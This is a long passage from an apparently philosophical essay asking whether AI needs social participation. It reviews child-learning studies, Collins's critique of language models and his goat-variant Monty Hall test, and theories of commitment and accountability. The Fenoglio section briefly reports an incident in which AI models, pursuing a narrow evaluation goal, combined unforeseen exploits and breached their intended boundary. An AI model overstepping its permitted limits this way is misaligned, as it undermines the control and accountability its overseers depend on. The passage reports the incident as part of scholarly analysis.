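Both age groups scored above chance with a responsive speaker in the room, and the older children also did so with an unresponsive one. Neither group reliably learned from video, even when the speaker on the screen was responding to them. Among the older children, the speaker's physical presence affected learning, but her responsiveness made no significant difference. The younger children's scores are weak evidence because they did not differ reliably across the four conditions.

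This doesn't refute Roseberry and colleagues, since the tasks were different. Troseth and colleagues note that children in the verb experiment heard each word 12 times, began with a session showing that the person on screen could respond to them, and were tested on screen. In the modi task, children had to apply a word taught with a flat picture to a solid object. Troseth and colleagues also collected their data before video chat was common. Nearly all the toddlers in their study watched television, and may have learned from it that people on screens don't talk about anything in the room. If so, they failed because of what they had learned about screens, not because learning a word requires a partner in the room.

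Combining results from many studies casts doubt on contingency as the whole explanation. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 122 results on children up to the age of six. On average, children learned less from video than face to face, by about half a standard deviation, though Strouse and Samson warn that publication bias may have inflated this figure. The gap shrank with age, but it was no smaller for live video than for recordings. The way the deficit develops in infancy is also hard to explain if what video lacks is a partner. *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development* reports that six-month-olds imitate a person on video as readily as one in the room, whereas twelve-month-olds need twice as many demonstrations on video.

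*Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video* is probably the most relevant of these experiments to whether an outsider can learn what a participant learns. In it, 64 toddlers either had an object named to them by a speaker or watched the speaker name it to another adult. Those who watched were significantly more likely to learn the word, both in person and on video. So a toddler can learn a word by watching a conversation she is not part of, and may even learn it better that way. Two adults talking may have given her clearer evidence of what the speaker meant than a stranger's attention did.

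In other cases, taking part gets in the way of learning. *Touchscreens for Whom?* cites two studies in which young children learned less from playing a digital game than from watching a recording of somebody else playing it. *I'm Doing Better on My Own* reports that adults learned vocabulary better alone. All these learners had already taken part in social life, though. A toddler who overhears the word "modi" already knows from her own life what it is to name something for somebody, and she may need that knowledge to learn as an onlooker.

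### Children who grew up in institutions

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project changed years of children's lives, whereas the experiments above changed a few minutes or hours. In 2001, researchers recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from the six institutions for young children in Bucharest. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to choose the half who would go to foster families. The rest received the usual care, which mostly meant staying in the institution. The project also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

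Randomisation matters here because, in ordinary adoption records, healthier or livelier children may find families sooner, which would make families look more beneficial than they are. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the two groups of 68 did not differ significantly at the start in developmental scores, weight or head circumference.

*Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that the foster children had better cognitive scores at 54 months than the usual-care group, but still scored significantly below children who had never lived in an institution. The review *Early stress exposure* adds that leaving the institution early may have been especially important. These comparisons probably understate the value of a family, because the researchers never prevented children in the usual-care group from leaving, and many of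 them moved to families too. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by the age of about 12, children from the two groups had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions.

The project is strong evidence that human intelligence needs care, but much weaker evidence that it needs participation in social life. A foster family provides conversation, affection, things to do and relief from stress together, so randomly assigning children to foster care cannot separate the effects of each. Some of the damage was also to abilities that aren't particularly social, such as associative learning, the basic capacity to learn which things go together, which many solitary animals have. This looks more like general harm to the ability to learn, as a poor diet might cause, than the result of missing a specifically social lesson.

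The children in the institutions were also members of a society. They lived with other children and with staff, and belonged to that small group as any toddler belongs to hers. The draw decided who would look after a child, but did not affect whether she was a member of a society.

Neither care nor recordings guarantee that a child will develop a particular ability. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* describes a case in which deaf parents tried without success to teach their hearing children spoken English through television. The children had a family and heard English, but apparently they also needed someone to speak it with. Because this is a case report and not an experiment, other differences between these children and those who learned to speak might explain the result.

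### Finding another person by touch

Two people trying to pass each other in a corridor sometimes keep stepping to the same side. Neither intends this, yet for a few seconds the interaction controls what both of them do. The philosophers Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo built their theory of participatory sense-making on cases like this. Their constitutive claim is that an interaction can become partly independent of the people in it, and that some social understanding arises in the interaction itself and cannot be reduced to what either person has in mind.

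*Carving Up Participation* (Zebrowski and McGraw, 2022) cites two experiments as evidence that human intelligence depends on taking part in social life. In one, pairs of people held linked handles and moved a mark to a target. The pairs finished faster than people working alone, even though partners spent much of their effort pushing against each other and many thought the other person was in the way.

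The better-known experiment is the perceptual crossing experiment of Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009). Two people who cannot see or hear each other move along the same invisible line with a computer mouse, and each feels a touch whenever they meet an object. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* describes three objects they can meet: the other person, a stationary object, and a lure that copies the other person's every movement at a fixed distance. All three feel exactly the same. The participants have to click when they think they have found the other person.

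They manage this more often than not, although they cannot tell from the touch alone which object they have met. When the two participants cross, both feel it, so both turn back and meet again. When one participant crosses the lure, the other person feels nothing and moves on, taking the lure along. Contact therefore tends to last longer with a person than with a lure. Enthusiasts conclude that the interaction itself distinguishes the person from the lure for the participants. A later version of the experiment, *The Feeling Is Mutual*, found that participants had a clearer sense of the other's presence when they had recognised each other, but not when only one had recognised the other.

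This experiment isolates live contingency better than any of the studies of children, because it involves no language, care or membership. But the result seems equally consistent with a more ordinary reading, that a participant who turns back to see whether the contact returns is gathering evidence, like someone who says "hello?" into a telephone. The participants could not succeed without interacting, but this does not by itself show that interaction is part of social understanding. People need light to recognise their friends by sight, and light is not part of social understanding. To support the constitutive claim, one would need a reason to count the interaction as part of the understanding and not merely as a condition for it.

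Even if the claim is right, machines could easily meet the standard this experiment sets. A short program that reverses direction whenever it touches something would presumably fall into the same pattern with a human partner, yet nobody would hold it to a promise. De Jaegher and Di Paolo would not count the program as a participant, because they require both parties to be autonomous. In their sense, an autonomous system is precarious and has to keep itself going, as a living thing does. Zebrowski and McGraw, who want to apply the theory to AGI in robots, look for a looser requirement and take up Di Paolo's suggestion that a machine might have habits, or a way of life, in place of a metabolism. Under either requirement, the difficulty for a machine would be what it is and what it needs, rather than whether it interacts.

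### One route or the only one?

Even if no human child would learn to speak or to understand other minds without years of company, that would not show that a machine needs company too. Every human grandmaster learned chess from other people and their games, but AlphaZero did not. To show that anything that learns to speak or to understand other minds must take part in social life, we would need to know what taking part supplies and that nothing else can supply it.

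In these experiments, much of what other people provide seems to make up for a baby's limits. She has little control over her attention, cannot choose her own lessons, and has trouble relating a picture to the thing it shows. She also needs far less data than a language model. Kuhl's infants showed a measurable effect after hearing about 33,000 syllables of Mandarin, while a language model trains on more text than anybody could read in a lifetime. Participation may be a very efficient way to learn, which matters a great deal to a child but less to a business that can afford to train a model inefficiently.

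The human evidence is also limited because nobody has varied membership by itself. An experiment that did so would have to give two groups of children the same care, conversation and company, but treat only one group's promises as binding. No ethics committee would allow this, and parents probably could not keep it up. So being answerable to others may still teach people something that care and conversation do not, and these studies would not have detected it.

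Although the general inference fails, a machine may still need to take part in social life. A language model, unlike AlphaZero, learns from the writing of people who did take part, so it may depend on social life indirectly. Learning from their writing is enough if it contains what they learned from one another, but the sociologist Harry Collins, among others, doubts that it contains all of it.

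## Can a system learn social reality from its written record?

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has argued for more than thirty years that computers will not match human intelligence until someone finds a way to make them members of a society. He has spent much of his career among physicists who look for gravitational waves, and watching them persuaded him that no one can learn everything a group knows by reading what it has written.

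### Knowledge that belongs to groups

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares a person to a thermometer in a liquid. A person's fluency in a language depends on the people around her, just as the thermometer's reading depends on the liquid. Groups also have what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which their members share through practice and cannot fully write down. For example, a physicist knows which journals to ignore but could not turn this into a rule that an outsider could follow.

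People acquire such knowledge by socialisation, which Collins divides into three stages. A child first learns to speak and picks up moral concepts at home, then learns to read and write at school, and later may learn the language and skills of a profession. Collins speculates that the idea of truth comes from the nursery. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time, so the child learns that things have right names, and learning to use those names is her first lesson in telling the truth. He thinks research teams are rather like families because both are small, trusting and careful about strangers, which gives newcomers a stable world to learn.

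A language model learns from writing without first being raised in a family. Its training text mixes the views of every group, including cranks, and it has little except statistics to tell them apart. Collins imagines a newborn who can read and whose only contact with the world is the internet. He thinks that, like a language model, she would form no stable picture of the world, even though she is conscious, so his argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious.

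Developers then try to repair the damage by having people grade the model's answers. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, with the developers as surrogate parents who arrive late. He concludes that language models lack both the early moral formation that members of a society receive and the current judgement of the groups whose writing they learned from.

The moral half of this seems weaker. Collins argues that language models write good English because nearly everyone who writes online is fluent. But nearly everyone who writes online also calls a dog a dog and expects people who break promises to apologise, so text is very stable on the matters that toddlers learn, even if it is chaotic about politics. His evidence that ChatGPT could not tell truth from falsehood is that it credited him with six books, of which one apparently did not exist and two were altered versions of other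 people's titles. This shows that the model was unreliable about a fairly obscure subject, but not that it had no concept of truth. An upbringing does not guarantee honesty either, since some people who have had one become fraudsters.

Collins has also had to move the line he draws. His earlier book *Artifictional Intelligence* argued that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, could not master human language unless the machine took part in society. One of his examples was a phrase from cricket, "I field at short leg", which Google Translate put into French and brought back as "I plant with short leg". Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, thought Collins was probably right about deep learning, but complained that the book said little about AI techniques and that about half its bibliography consisted of Collins's own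 work. Baum suspected that advanced AI would need only limited interaction with people. He cited a survey he had helped to run, in which most AGI researchers thought a text or voice interface would probably be enough. (The survey asked whether an AI needs a body, not whether it needs an upbringing, so it answers only part of Collins's argument.)

Fluent chatbots arrived within a few years of the review, and Collins accepts that the improvement was startling. He defends his method by saying that outside critics should act as a "red team" and claim that builders will never manage a given task without socialisation, because everyone learns if the claim turns out to be false. That is a sensible way to do research, but it means readers should treat the limits he announces as hypotheses.

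### Passing as a physicist

Collins is more sympathetic to language models than many critics, because he does not think a machine needs a body. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) defend the idea of interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. They imagine a talking lion cub raised among people, which would learn to discuss chairs as we do although its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on one. They also propose a bold version of the idea, the strong interactional hypothesis, under which someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

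Collins tested this on himself in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine more specialists then read the disguised answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist, although he could not do the calculations or help to build a detector. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the setup helped him, because it banned mathematical questions, nobody asked about his PhD supervisor, and an editor removed clues of style.

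He repeated the exercise in 2015, after several years of less contact with the field. This time there were eight questions, and markers gave each answer one to four points, so the maximum was 32. The table gives each group's average total.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
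| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above scientists who worked down the corridor. The inexperienced markers could hardly tell the participants apart. With so few people in each group, small differences mean little, but the gap between 25 and 19 is fairly large.

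This result is mixed evidence on whether a language model could learn to talk about a field well from text alone. Collins never practised the physics, so practice is apparently not necessary for talking about it well. But from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with the physicists than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists, and went to nearly all their conferences. Nobody in the test had learned the field by reading alone. The best of the astronomers came closest, since he relied on seminars, semi-popular articles and papers he had seen on committees, but he had read only a tiny fraction of what a language model trains on.

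Collins also argued with the physicists, which a reader cannot do. In 2000 he told Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, that LIGO needed more research on noise before anyone built the full-size machines. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required noise level, and that the extra length of the four-kilometre detectors would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the configuration the big detectors would use. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he thought this would take hard work and was not a fundamental problem. Collins was participating in the sense that others could challenge him and he could answer. But he had no standing to contribute to the physics itself, and Collins and Evans think this was right because he was there as an analyst,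 however much he knew.

He believes that interactional expertise fades without constant contact, and one of his mistakes in 2015 illustrates this. Asked why a future detector should go underground, he gave shifting air masses as the main reason and thought the physicists had got the answer wrong. The field had decided that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more. However, this newer view had appeared in a review article in 2011, so he could have avoided the mistake by reading.

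His other loss, no longer knowing many of the people involved, was harder to repair. When the first detected signal arrived in September 2015, he saved emails about it from 45 people in two days, and he knew only about 20 of them. He estimates that a few years earlier he would have known about 40. Without knowing who was careful and who was usually wrong, he could not tell how seriously to take what they wrote.

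### A paper that specialists would not read

Physicists use the same kind of judgement when they decide what to ignore. In late 2010, Collins received a published paper from a physicist he calls John Clapham. It claimed that LIGO could never work because its light travels through a vacuum. Collins emailed the paper to 12 specialists, as he reports in *Rejecting knowledge claims*. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further, although one called it professionally done. Eight had never heard of the journal, and nine had never heard of the author. Only one said he could dismiss the paper at once on purely technical grounds.

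Collins drew up a list of eight cues from their answers and his own knowledge of the field. They included the obscure journal, the author's thin record, a high number of self-citations, and a dispute with relativity that most physicists had stopped taking seriously decades ago. Despite his years in the field, Collins could use only the last of these himself. He had never heard of the journal either, but he didn't know whether a physicist should have.

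*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) uses this case to argue that language models cannot judge science at its frontier, because experts learn what to ignore largely by talking to one another in small groups, and models have no access to this talk. Collins and Thorne tested models on other questions but did not show any model Clapham's paper, so the claim that a model would misjudge it is a prediction.

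Collins and Thorne's first question was "Do vaccines cause autism?" They put it to several versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, as well as Claude, Copilot and Mistral, among others. (Their text gives the number of models as 18, but their table lists 19.) Every model answered no. Collins and Thorne say this is either because the written record now agrees or because developers had put the right answer in "by hand".

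Even so, this success is not trivial. The Andrew Wakefield paper that started the scare was still being cited long after scientists had rejected it. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) found 2,142 citations on Google Scholar in August 2015, more than 30 of them from that year. Someone counting only citations might think Wakefield's paper was influential and respected. To get the answer right from text, a model has to pick up what the citing authors thought of it.

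### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne wanted a question that nobody had yet discussed in print, so they altered the famous Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. She should switch, because her first box has a one-in-three chance of containing the car and the remaining box has a two-in-three chance. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse.

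In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 20 models whether the contestant should switch. The models included ChatGPT 4o and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude. All 20 advised switching, and most of those that mentioned the apocalypse said the logic still held. Fourteen people also replied, but Collins and Thorne discarded four of their replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that survivors would prefer a goat, which gives milk and does not need petrol. A contestant who wants a goat is better off sticking, because her box has a two in three chance of hiding one.

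Collins and Thorne conclude that models look cleverer over time mainly because people write down more answers. They don't deny that better designs and training help, but they argue that a model fails again when somebody asks something new. Their example is an earlier variant of the puzzle, with glass doors, which ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 and later got right, presumably because people had discussed it online.

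The models and the people differed strikingly, but the comparison was uneven. The people first received an explanation of the original puzzle and its solution, so they had good reason to wonder what the new detail was for. The models apparently received only the question. Some human replies were also discarded, including one that was simply "yes".

The experiment also provides little evidence about socialisation. Novels and films about the end of the world are full of people who need food more than cars, so the models' training text almost certainly contained the relevant idea. The models failed to apply it to a puzzle with a very familiar answer. Collins and Thorne call it "overshadowing" when a standard answer is so common that a model overlooks a changed detail. In their example, GPT-4o put the chance of finding a cat alive at 50%, although the question said that the cat was dead when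 it went into the box. They admit that their own puzzle might be another case.

One of Collins and Thorne's observations counts against their explanation. Collins invented a version in which the doors are opaque but the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this version perfectly, though it is unlikely that anybody had discussed it online. Collins and Thorne say that how ChatGPT did so remains a puzzle.

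Collins and Thorne expect newer models to do better within a year or two, because people will have discussed their puzzle by then. This makes the theory hard to test with any single question, since they can attribute a failure to a lack of socialisation and a success to a change in the written record. A fairer test would use many new variants, each written after the model's training ended, and give people and models the same instructions. The April 2025 panel predates GPT-6 Astra by more than a year. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 make it hard to argue that models fail at whatever nobody has written about. Those games are not social, though, so the results don't show that Astra could tell which physicists to believe.

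### What prediction forces a model to learn

The best reply to Collins starts from the loss that developers reduce in pretraining. Averaged over many tokens, this loss has two parts:

$$\text{average loss} = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Here $p$ is the true pattern of probabilities in the text and $p_\theta$ is the model's estimate of it. $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text is in itself, and no model can reduce it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. So every regularity the model misses, including the social ones, raises its loss.

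Suppose we collect stories in which somebody repays a loan late, with these invented figures. Half the borrowers were in hospital, and their lenders forgive them 80% of the time. The other half simply forgot, and their lenders forgive them 30% of the time. A model that ignores the excuse can do no better than predict a 55% chance of forgiveness in every case, which gives an average loss of about 0.69. A model that uses the excuse can reduce this to about 0.56. Training therefore pushes the model to distinguish good excuses from bad ones, even without an instruction to do so.

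The written record is rich in material of this kind. People seldom write down a rule while everyone follows it, but they write a great deal when somebody breaks it. Court judgments, letters of complaint, apologies and minutes of disciplinary hearings record who objected, what the offender said, and whether others accepted it. To predict them well, a model needs something that works like an account of duties, sanctions and excuses. (Whether a system that can predict an apology could ever owe one is a separate question.)

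This reply also weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. Knowledge is tacit when people cannot state it as a rule, but their writing may still reflect it. Collins points out that nobody could say how many self-citations are too many. A language model can learn this from thousands of examples, much as an apprentice does, without being given an exact threshold.

A much simpler program could have picked out Clapham's paper. Physicists post new work on a server called arXiv, which uses automatic filters to compare the vocabulary and style of each submission with those of existing papers. In the year to July 2015, the filters caught 88% of the physics submissions that human moderators rejected, excluding those they could not process. Collins and colleagues report that the filters would also have flagged Clapham's paper. The server also showed publicly that his 40 most recent papers there were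 all in its "general physics" category, which physicists take less seriously.

Collins and Thorne anticipate some of this. They allow that models might stumble on the experts' criteria through statistics, but object that such criteria would rule out every new idea, since new ideas are rare in the text at first. This objection would hold against a model that treated unusual claims as false, but a model can also learn how scientists have received unusual claims from different kinds of people. The specialists themselves ignored Clapham without studying him closely, and one of them acknowledged the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

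### Absent, rare or out of date

The reply works only for what the text contains, and the formula weights each regularity by how often it matters. If the late-loan stories supplied one token in a billion, learning to tell the excuses apart would reduce a model's overall average loss by only about a ten-billionth. The model would probably use its limited capacity for something else. Such rare knowledge is in the record, and larger models, better training or a good search tool can help to recover it. The failure with the goats is probably an example, since the text contained both the puzzle and the value of goats but hardly ever in the same place.

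Other knowledge is missing because nobody wrote it down. Collins's best example is a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, who founded the search for gravitational waves. The paper claimed a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays, which would have deserved a Nobel Prize if true. But most specialists had stopped believing Weber's detections around 1975, and when Collins asked around in the late 1990s, he found nobody who had read the paper. Collins and colleagues ran it through the arXiv filters, which passed it as normal physics.

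Nothing in the paper itself shows that specialists ignored it, and people don't usually publish a note to say that they haven't read something. A lack of citations is also weak evidence, because about 11% of the published papers in one branch of theoretical high-energy physics had none, excluding self-citations, and most of those were presumably just uninteresting. But the filters used only the paper, whereas a language model also learns from what others wrote about the paper's author. Collins described Weber's loss of credibility in a 2004 book, so a model trained after that could learn what the physicists had known eight years earlier, in 1996.

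The record can also be accurate but out of date. A model's training text ends on a certain date, and while a search tool can add later publications, it can't supply views that specialists have so far shared only in conversation. This matters most while a dispute is unresolved. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, urged members of parliament to read the literature on the internet about the dangers of the HIV drug AZT for themselves. By then, Collins writes, there was virtually no disagreement among mainstream scientists about giving such drugs to pregnant women for a short time. The sceptics could no longer publish in mainstream journals, but they still appeared in fringe ones. A careful reader might have noticed this shift, so the record did contain some evidence of the scientists' agreement.

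### Would it help to listen in?

If the missing knowledge is in conversation, developers could try exposing models to it. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a language model in a community of physicists, where it would pick up understanding from their talk, as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins also lacks. They also warn that feeding large amounts of uncontrolled speech into models would be dangerous, because scientific groups keep their discussions useful by controlling who takes part.

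The model might not have to speak. Some of the toddlers in the previous section learned a word better by overhearing two adults than when a speaker addressed them. But an eavesdropper cannot ask a question to clear up her confusion, as Collins could with Barish. A model that could ask the physicists questions would have Collins's advantage, even if nobody treated it as a colleague.

Getting access to private remarks may be the harder part. When Collins told a physicist that he found an argument very weird, the physicist replied that it was less weird considering who had made it. People make such remarks to someone they trust not to repeat them. They might say less in front of a system that records everything for a company, particularly if the system would lose nothing by passing it on. Membership would then matter even if it is not itself a way of learning, because members tell each other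 things they keep from outsiders.

A transcript of every conversation in a group would not contain a verdict the group had yet to reach. Weber's paper had no credibility among physicists because they did not accept it, much as a banknote has value because people accept it. A good enough model might predict the physicists' verdict on the paper before they had finished arguing, but it could help make that verdict only if they counted its judgement as one of theirs.

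## Can a machine make a commitment, or only produce the words for one?

If physicists counted a language model's judgement as one of their own, they would expect the model to defend it when somebody objected. The American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks language is mainly a matter of answering for what we say in this way. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which the players keep score of one another.

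A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment to accept what follows from her claim and to give reasons for it if someone challenges her. She may also have an entitlement to make the claim, perhaps because she saw the thing happen. A gambler who announces the winner of tomorrow's race has the commitment without the entitlement. Each person keeps score of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including her own. There is no official score, so people whose scores differ have to argue it out.

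### The score on a fifty-dollar loan

Suppose Paul says to Ruth, "Could you lend me fifty dollars? I get paid on Thursday, so I'll pay you back on Friday." He has made an assertion about his payday and a promise about the money. Ruth thought Paul's firm paid on Mondays, so she asks him about it. Paul has to support his claim ("they moved it because of the holiday") or withdraw it. If he supports it, Ruth can repeat it to a colleague, and she can send the colleague to Paul if the colleague doubts it.

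The promise changes what each of them may do and must do. The table shows the score that Ruth keeps.

| | Paul | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loan | Owes Ruth nothing | May spend her fifty dollars as she likes |
| After the promise and the handover | Must pay fifty dollars on Friday, and may spend the money until then | May ask for fifty dollars on Friday, but not before |
| On Saturday, if he has not paid | Must still pay, and owes her an explanation | May demand the money, and may refuse to take his word next time |

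Paul's own score may differ, perhaps because he thought they had agreed on the following Friday. If so, he can tell Ruth, and she can remind him of his exact words. The last row matters because a promise that Paul could break without changing the score would be worth nothing to Ruth.

Suppose Ruth lends the money to a language model that has access to a bank account and writes "I'll pay you back on Friday". At first everything looks the same. She can ask where the money will come from, and the model will give a sensible answer. If she pastes in the conversation and asks who owes what, it will probably answer correctly.

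On Friday, Ruth opens a new conversation, and the model has no record of a loan. She shows it the transcript, and it apologises. If the account is empty, she can refuse to lend to the model again, but her refusal makes no difference to it because thousands of other people are talking to it. Her colleagues would probably say that the owner of the account owes her fifty dollars, or that she was foolish. No one keeping score would enter the debt against the model, even though it produced the right words at each step.

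### What the words mean

Some critics would object even to calling them words. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues call language models "stochastic parrots" because no intention to communicate lies behind their text. Mitchell Green, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, disagrees. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, relies on distinctions that J. L. Austin drew between three things a speaker can do:

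- In a phatic act, she utters words as words of a language, in a way that is sensitive to their grammar.
- In a locutionary act, she also knows what they mean.
- In an illocutionary act, she commits herself to what she says, as when she claims or reports something.

If Green said "Mbwa anabweka" (Swahili for "the dog barks") knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb, he would still perform a phatic act, and the sentence would still be true or false. Dust that happened to settle in the same pattern would not form words, because grammar would have had no part in producing the pattern. Language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform at least phatic acts and that their words carry their usual meaning.

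This seems right, and it means that the model's "I'll pay you back on Friday" is a sentence about repaying money. But Green deliberately takes no position on whether models can perform illocutionary acts such as promising, and he points out that actors say their lines without committing themselves to them.

People can evidently make a binding commitment without understanding each of its terms, since courts routinely hold them to contracts that they signed without reading, so long as they are able to enter a contract. A failure to understand the sentence may therefore not be what stops the model from promising, even though few people would hold Green to a promise that he recited in Swahili without knowing what it meant.

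### Following a norm and owning it

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track norms and adapt to them, from norm-responsibility, the capacity to own one's commitments and answer for them. He thinks that language models have plenty of norm-sensitivity but no norm-responsibility.

His main example is a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. When a user corrects it, it responds with agreement, an apology and the correct answer, Canberra. In a new conversation, it may give Sydney again. Training has made apologies likely after corrections, but the model has not taken back a claim in the way a person would.

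In a revised version of the paper, Leighton says norm-responsible speakers do four things: they recognise their utterances as their own commitments, acknowledge errors as theirs, give reasons while understanding what the reasons are for, and bear the consequences. He calls a model's sentences "commitment-apt", meaning that they can work as claims in a conversation, but he assigns the commitments themselves to people. Developers answer for how they trained the model, deployers for where they deployed it, and users for how much they relied on it.

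Many systems now write out their reasoning before answering and store notes between conversations, so the correction about Canberra can carry over to a new conversation. Leighton replies that a system can retrieve an old statement without taking responsibility for it. A model may reason its way to one answer on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday without any pressure to reconcile them. To be norm-responsible, it would have to identify the earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint, and then defend, revise or retract it.

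Software could apparently satisfy much of those conditions, strict as they sound. A lending agent could record every promise it makes, check the record before making another, and contact the lender when it finds two that conflict. Leighton could say that the agent still lacks self-awareness, which he thinks all four abilities require. But then it is unclear what the agent would fail to *do*. He limits his claim to current designs, but also insists that better training will not close the gap.

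Human debtors also raise a problem for Leighton. Suppose Paul has an accident and permanently forgets that he promised to repay a loan from Ruth. He no longer recognises the promise as his, but he still owes her the money. Leighton could reply that Paul can still own commitments in general, and that he would acknowledge this one if Ruth showed him proof. That is a fair answer for Paul, but it suggests that whether somebody owes a particular debt depends on more than what is going on in their head.

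### Standing as a position

Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that it doesn't depend on the debtor's abilities at all. In *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026), he uses Brandom's account to argue that people and language models really do communicate, but that people do all the scorekeeping. He gives three conditions that define this asymmetry:

1. Only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness. Ruth decides whether the model's answer about the money is good enough.
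2. Only people bear commitments and accountability. If the loan goes wrong, the consequences attach to whoever put the model to work or relied on it.
3. An output has practical standing only if people take it up. A promise that nobody ever reads changes no one's score.

According to Fenoglio, a speaker can make a commitment only if she has a position in a practice where others can challenge her, sanction her and withdraw her entitlements. Making a model more capable does not give it such a position, and no behaviour can prove that a system has one. A spectator at a football match, for example, may judge every foul better than the referee, but she cannot send anyone off. A better model is only more persuasive, which makes people more likely to forget that these conditions still apply.

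Fenoglio bases this partly on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about rules, which the philosopher Saul Kripke later sharpened. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She may have been following the rule for addition, or a rule that gives the same answers for those numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Both rules fit everything she has done. Kripke argued that no fact about her alone settles which rule she was following, and that it makes sense to call her next answer right or wrong only because other people can correct her.

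If this argument works, it applies to people too, since a human being who had always lived alone could not follow rules either. It shows that a machine would need a community, as people do, but it doesn't give people an advantage over machines. Fenoglio accepts something close to this. He rules out inferring a system's standing from its abilities and denies that a machine could "cross the line from its own side", but he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a position.

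His three conditions are not equally convincing. Software can already buy from other software, and the seller may have to deliver before any person has read the order. Fenoglio replies that people will interpret the exchange later, as part of oversight. But the order already seems valid before then, because people accept the general practice of ordering by computer. Searle would likewise say that a loan is valid even if nobody else in the office knows about it.

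The condition on correctness is also doubtful, since developers now use models to grade other models' answers. Fenoglio would say that people chose the standards. But people also choose the standards for a junior examiner who follows a marking scheme, and we still say that she enforces them. She differs from the software in being accountable for her marks.

So the argument depends mostly on the second condition, which does describe present practice. Fenoglio discusses an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, pursuing a narrow goal in an evaluation, combined exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond their intended boundary. He points out that people had set the goal, the permissions and the boundary, and that human institutions detected the breach and answered for it. He agrees that real-time control can fail in this way, but denies that accountability then moves to the models.

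His argument explains why a model with no position cannot make a commitment, however well it talks, but it doesn't settle whether anybody should give the model a position. The model's behaviour could matter a great deal to that decision, much as an unlicensed driver gets a licence by driving well for an examiner.

### Does a company own its promises?

Corporations are a useful test for both sceptics because they have standing but no mind of their own. When a manager signs a warehouse lease for a company, the company owes the rent even if other managers have forgotten the lease or never heard of it. No single employee needs to know everything the company has promised. The company itself has no self-awareness, so a debtor does not need self-awareness to owe money.

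Leighton could answer that a company has people inside it who own their commitments. In the early 1990s, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered using corporations as a precedent for making AI systems legal persons. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood adapted from a 2026 book, reports that he rejected the comparison on similar grounds, because corporations still seemed to him to require the rights, privileges and property of human beings.

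Whether this reply works depends on what the people contribute. When the landlord complains about the rent, somebody at the company reads the letter, decides whether he is right, and either pays or contests the claim. Software could do each of these things, perhaps badly. But people also have something to lose, which is harder to replace. Shareholders lose money if the company fails, and managers may lose their jobs or go to prison. If nobody inside a company could lose anything, it could still sign promises, but they would be worth much less.

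The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has examined how small the human contribution can be. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes his argument that existing American law may already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company, which protects its owners from its debts. The system would exercise the company's rights, which would effectively become its own. This would not require court approval or a change in legislation.

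If the loophole works, a corporation could operate without any person making its decisions. But when a company borrows money, the company owes it, and its director does not. An AI director could likewise bind the company by signing and still owe nothing itself. Bayern's argument therefore shows that a machine might make commitments for a company, but not that it could make them on its own account.

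### Whom does an agent's agreement bind?

In law, an agent is someone, such as an estate agent, who can make agreements on behalf of another person, the principal. The principal has to honour any deal the agent makes within her authority, but if she goes beyond it, the other side can usually sue her. An AI agent can't be sued, so the other side can only sue the people behind it.

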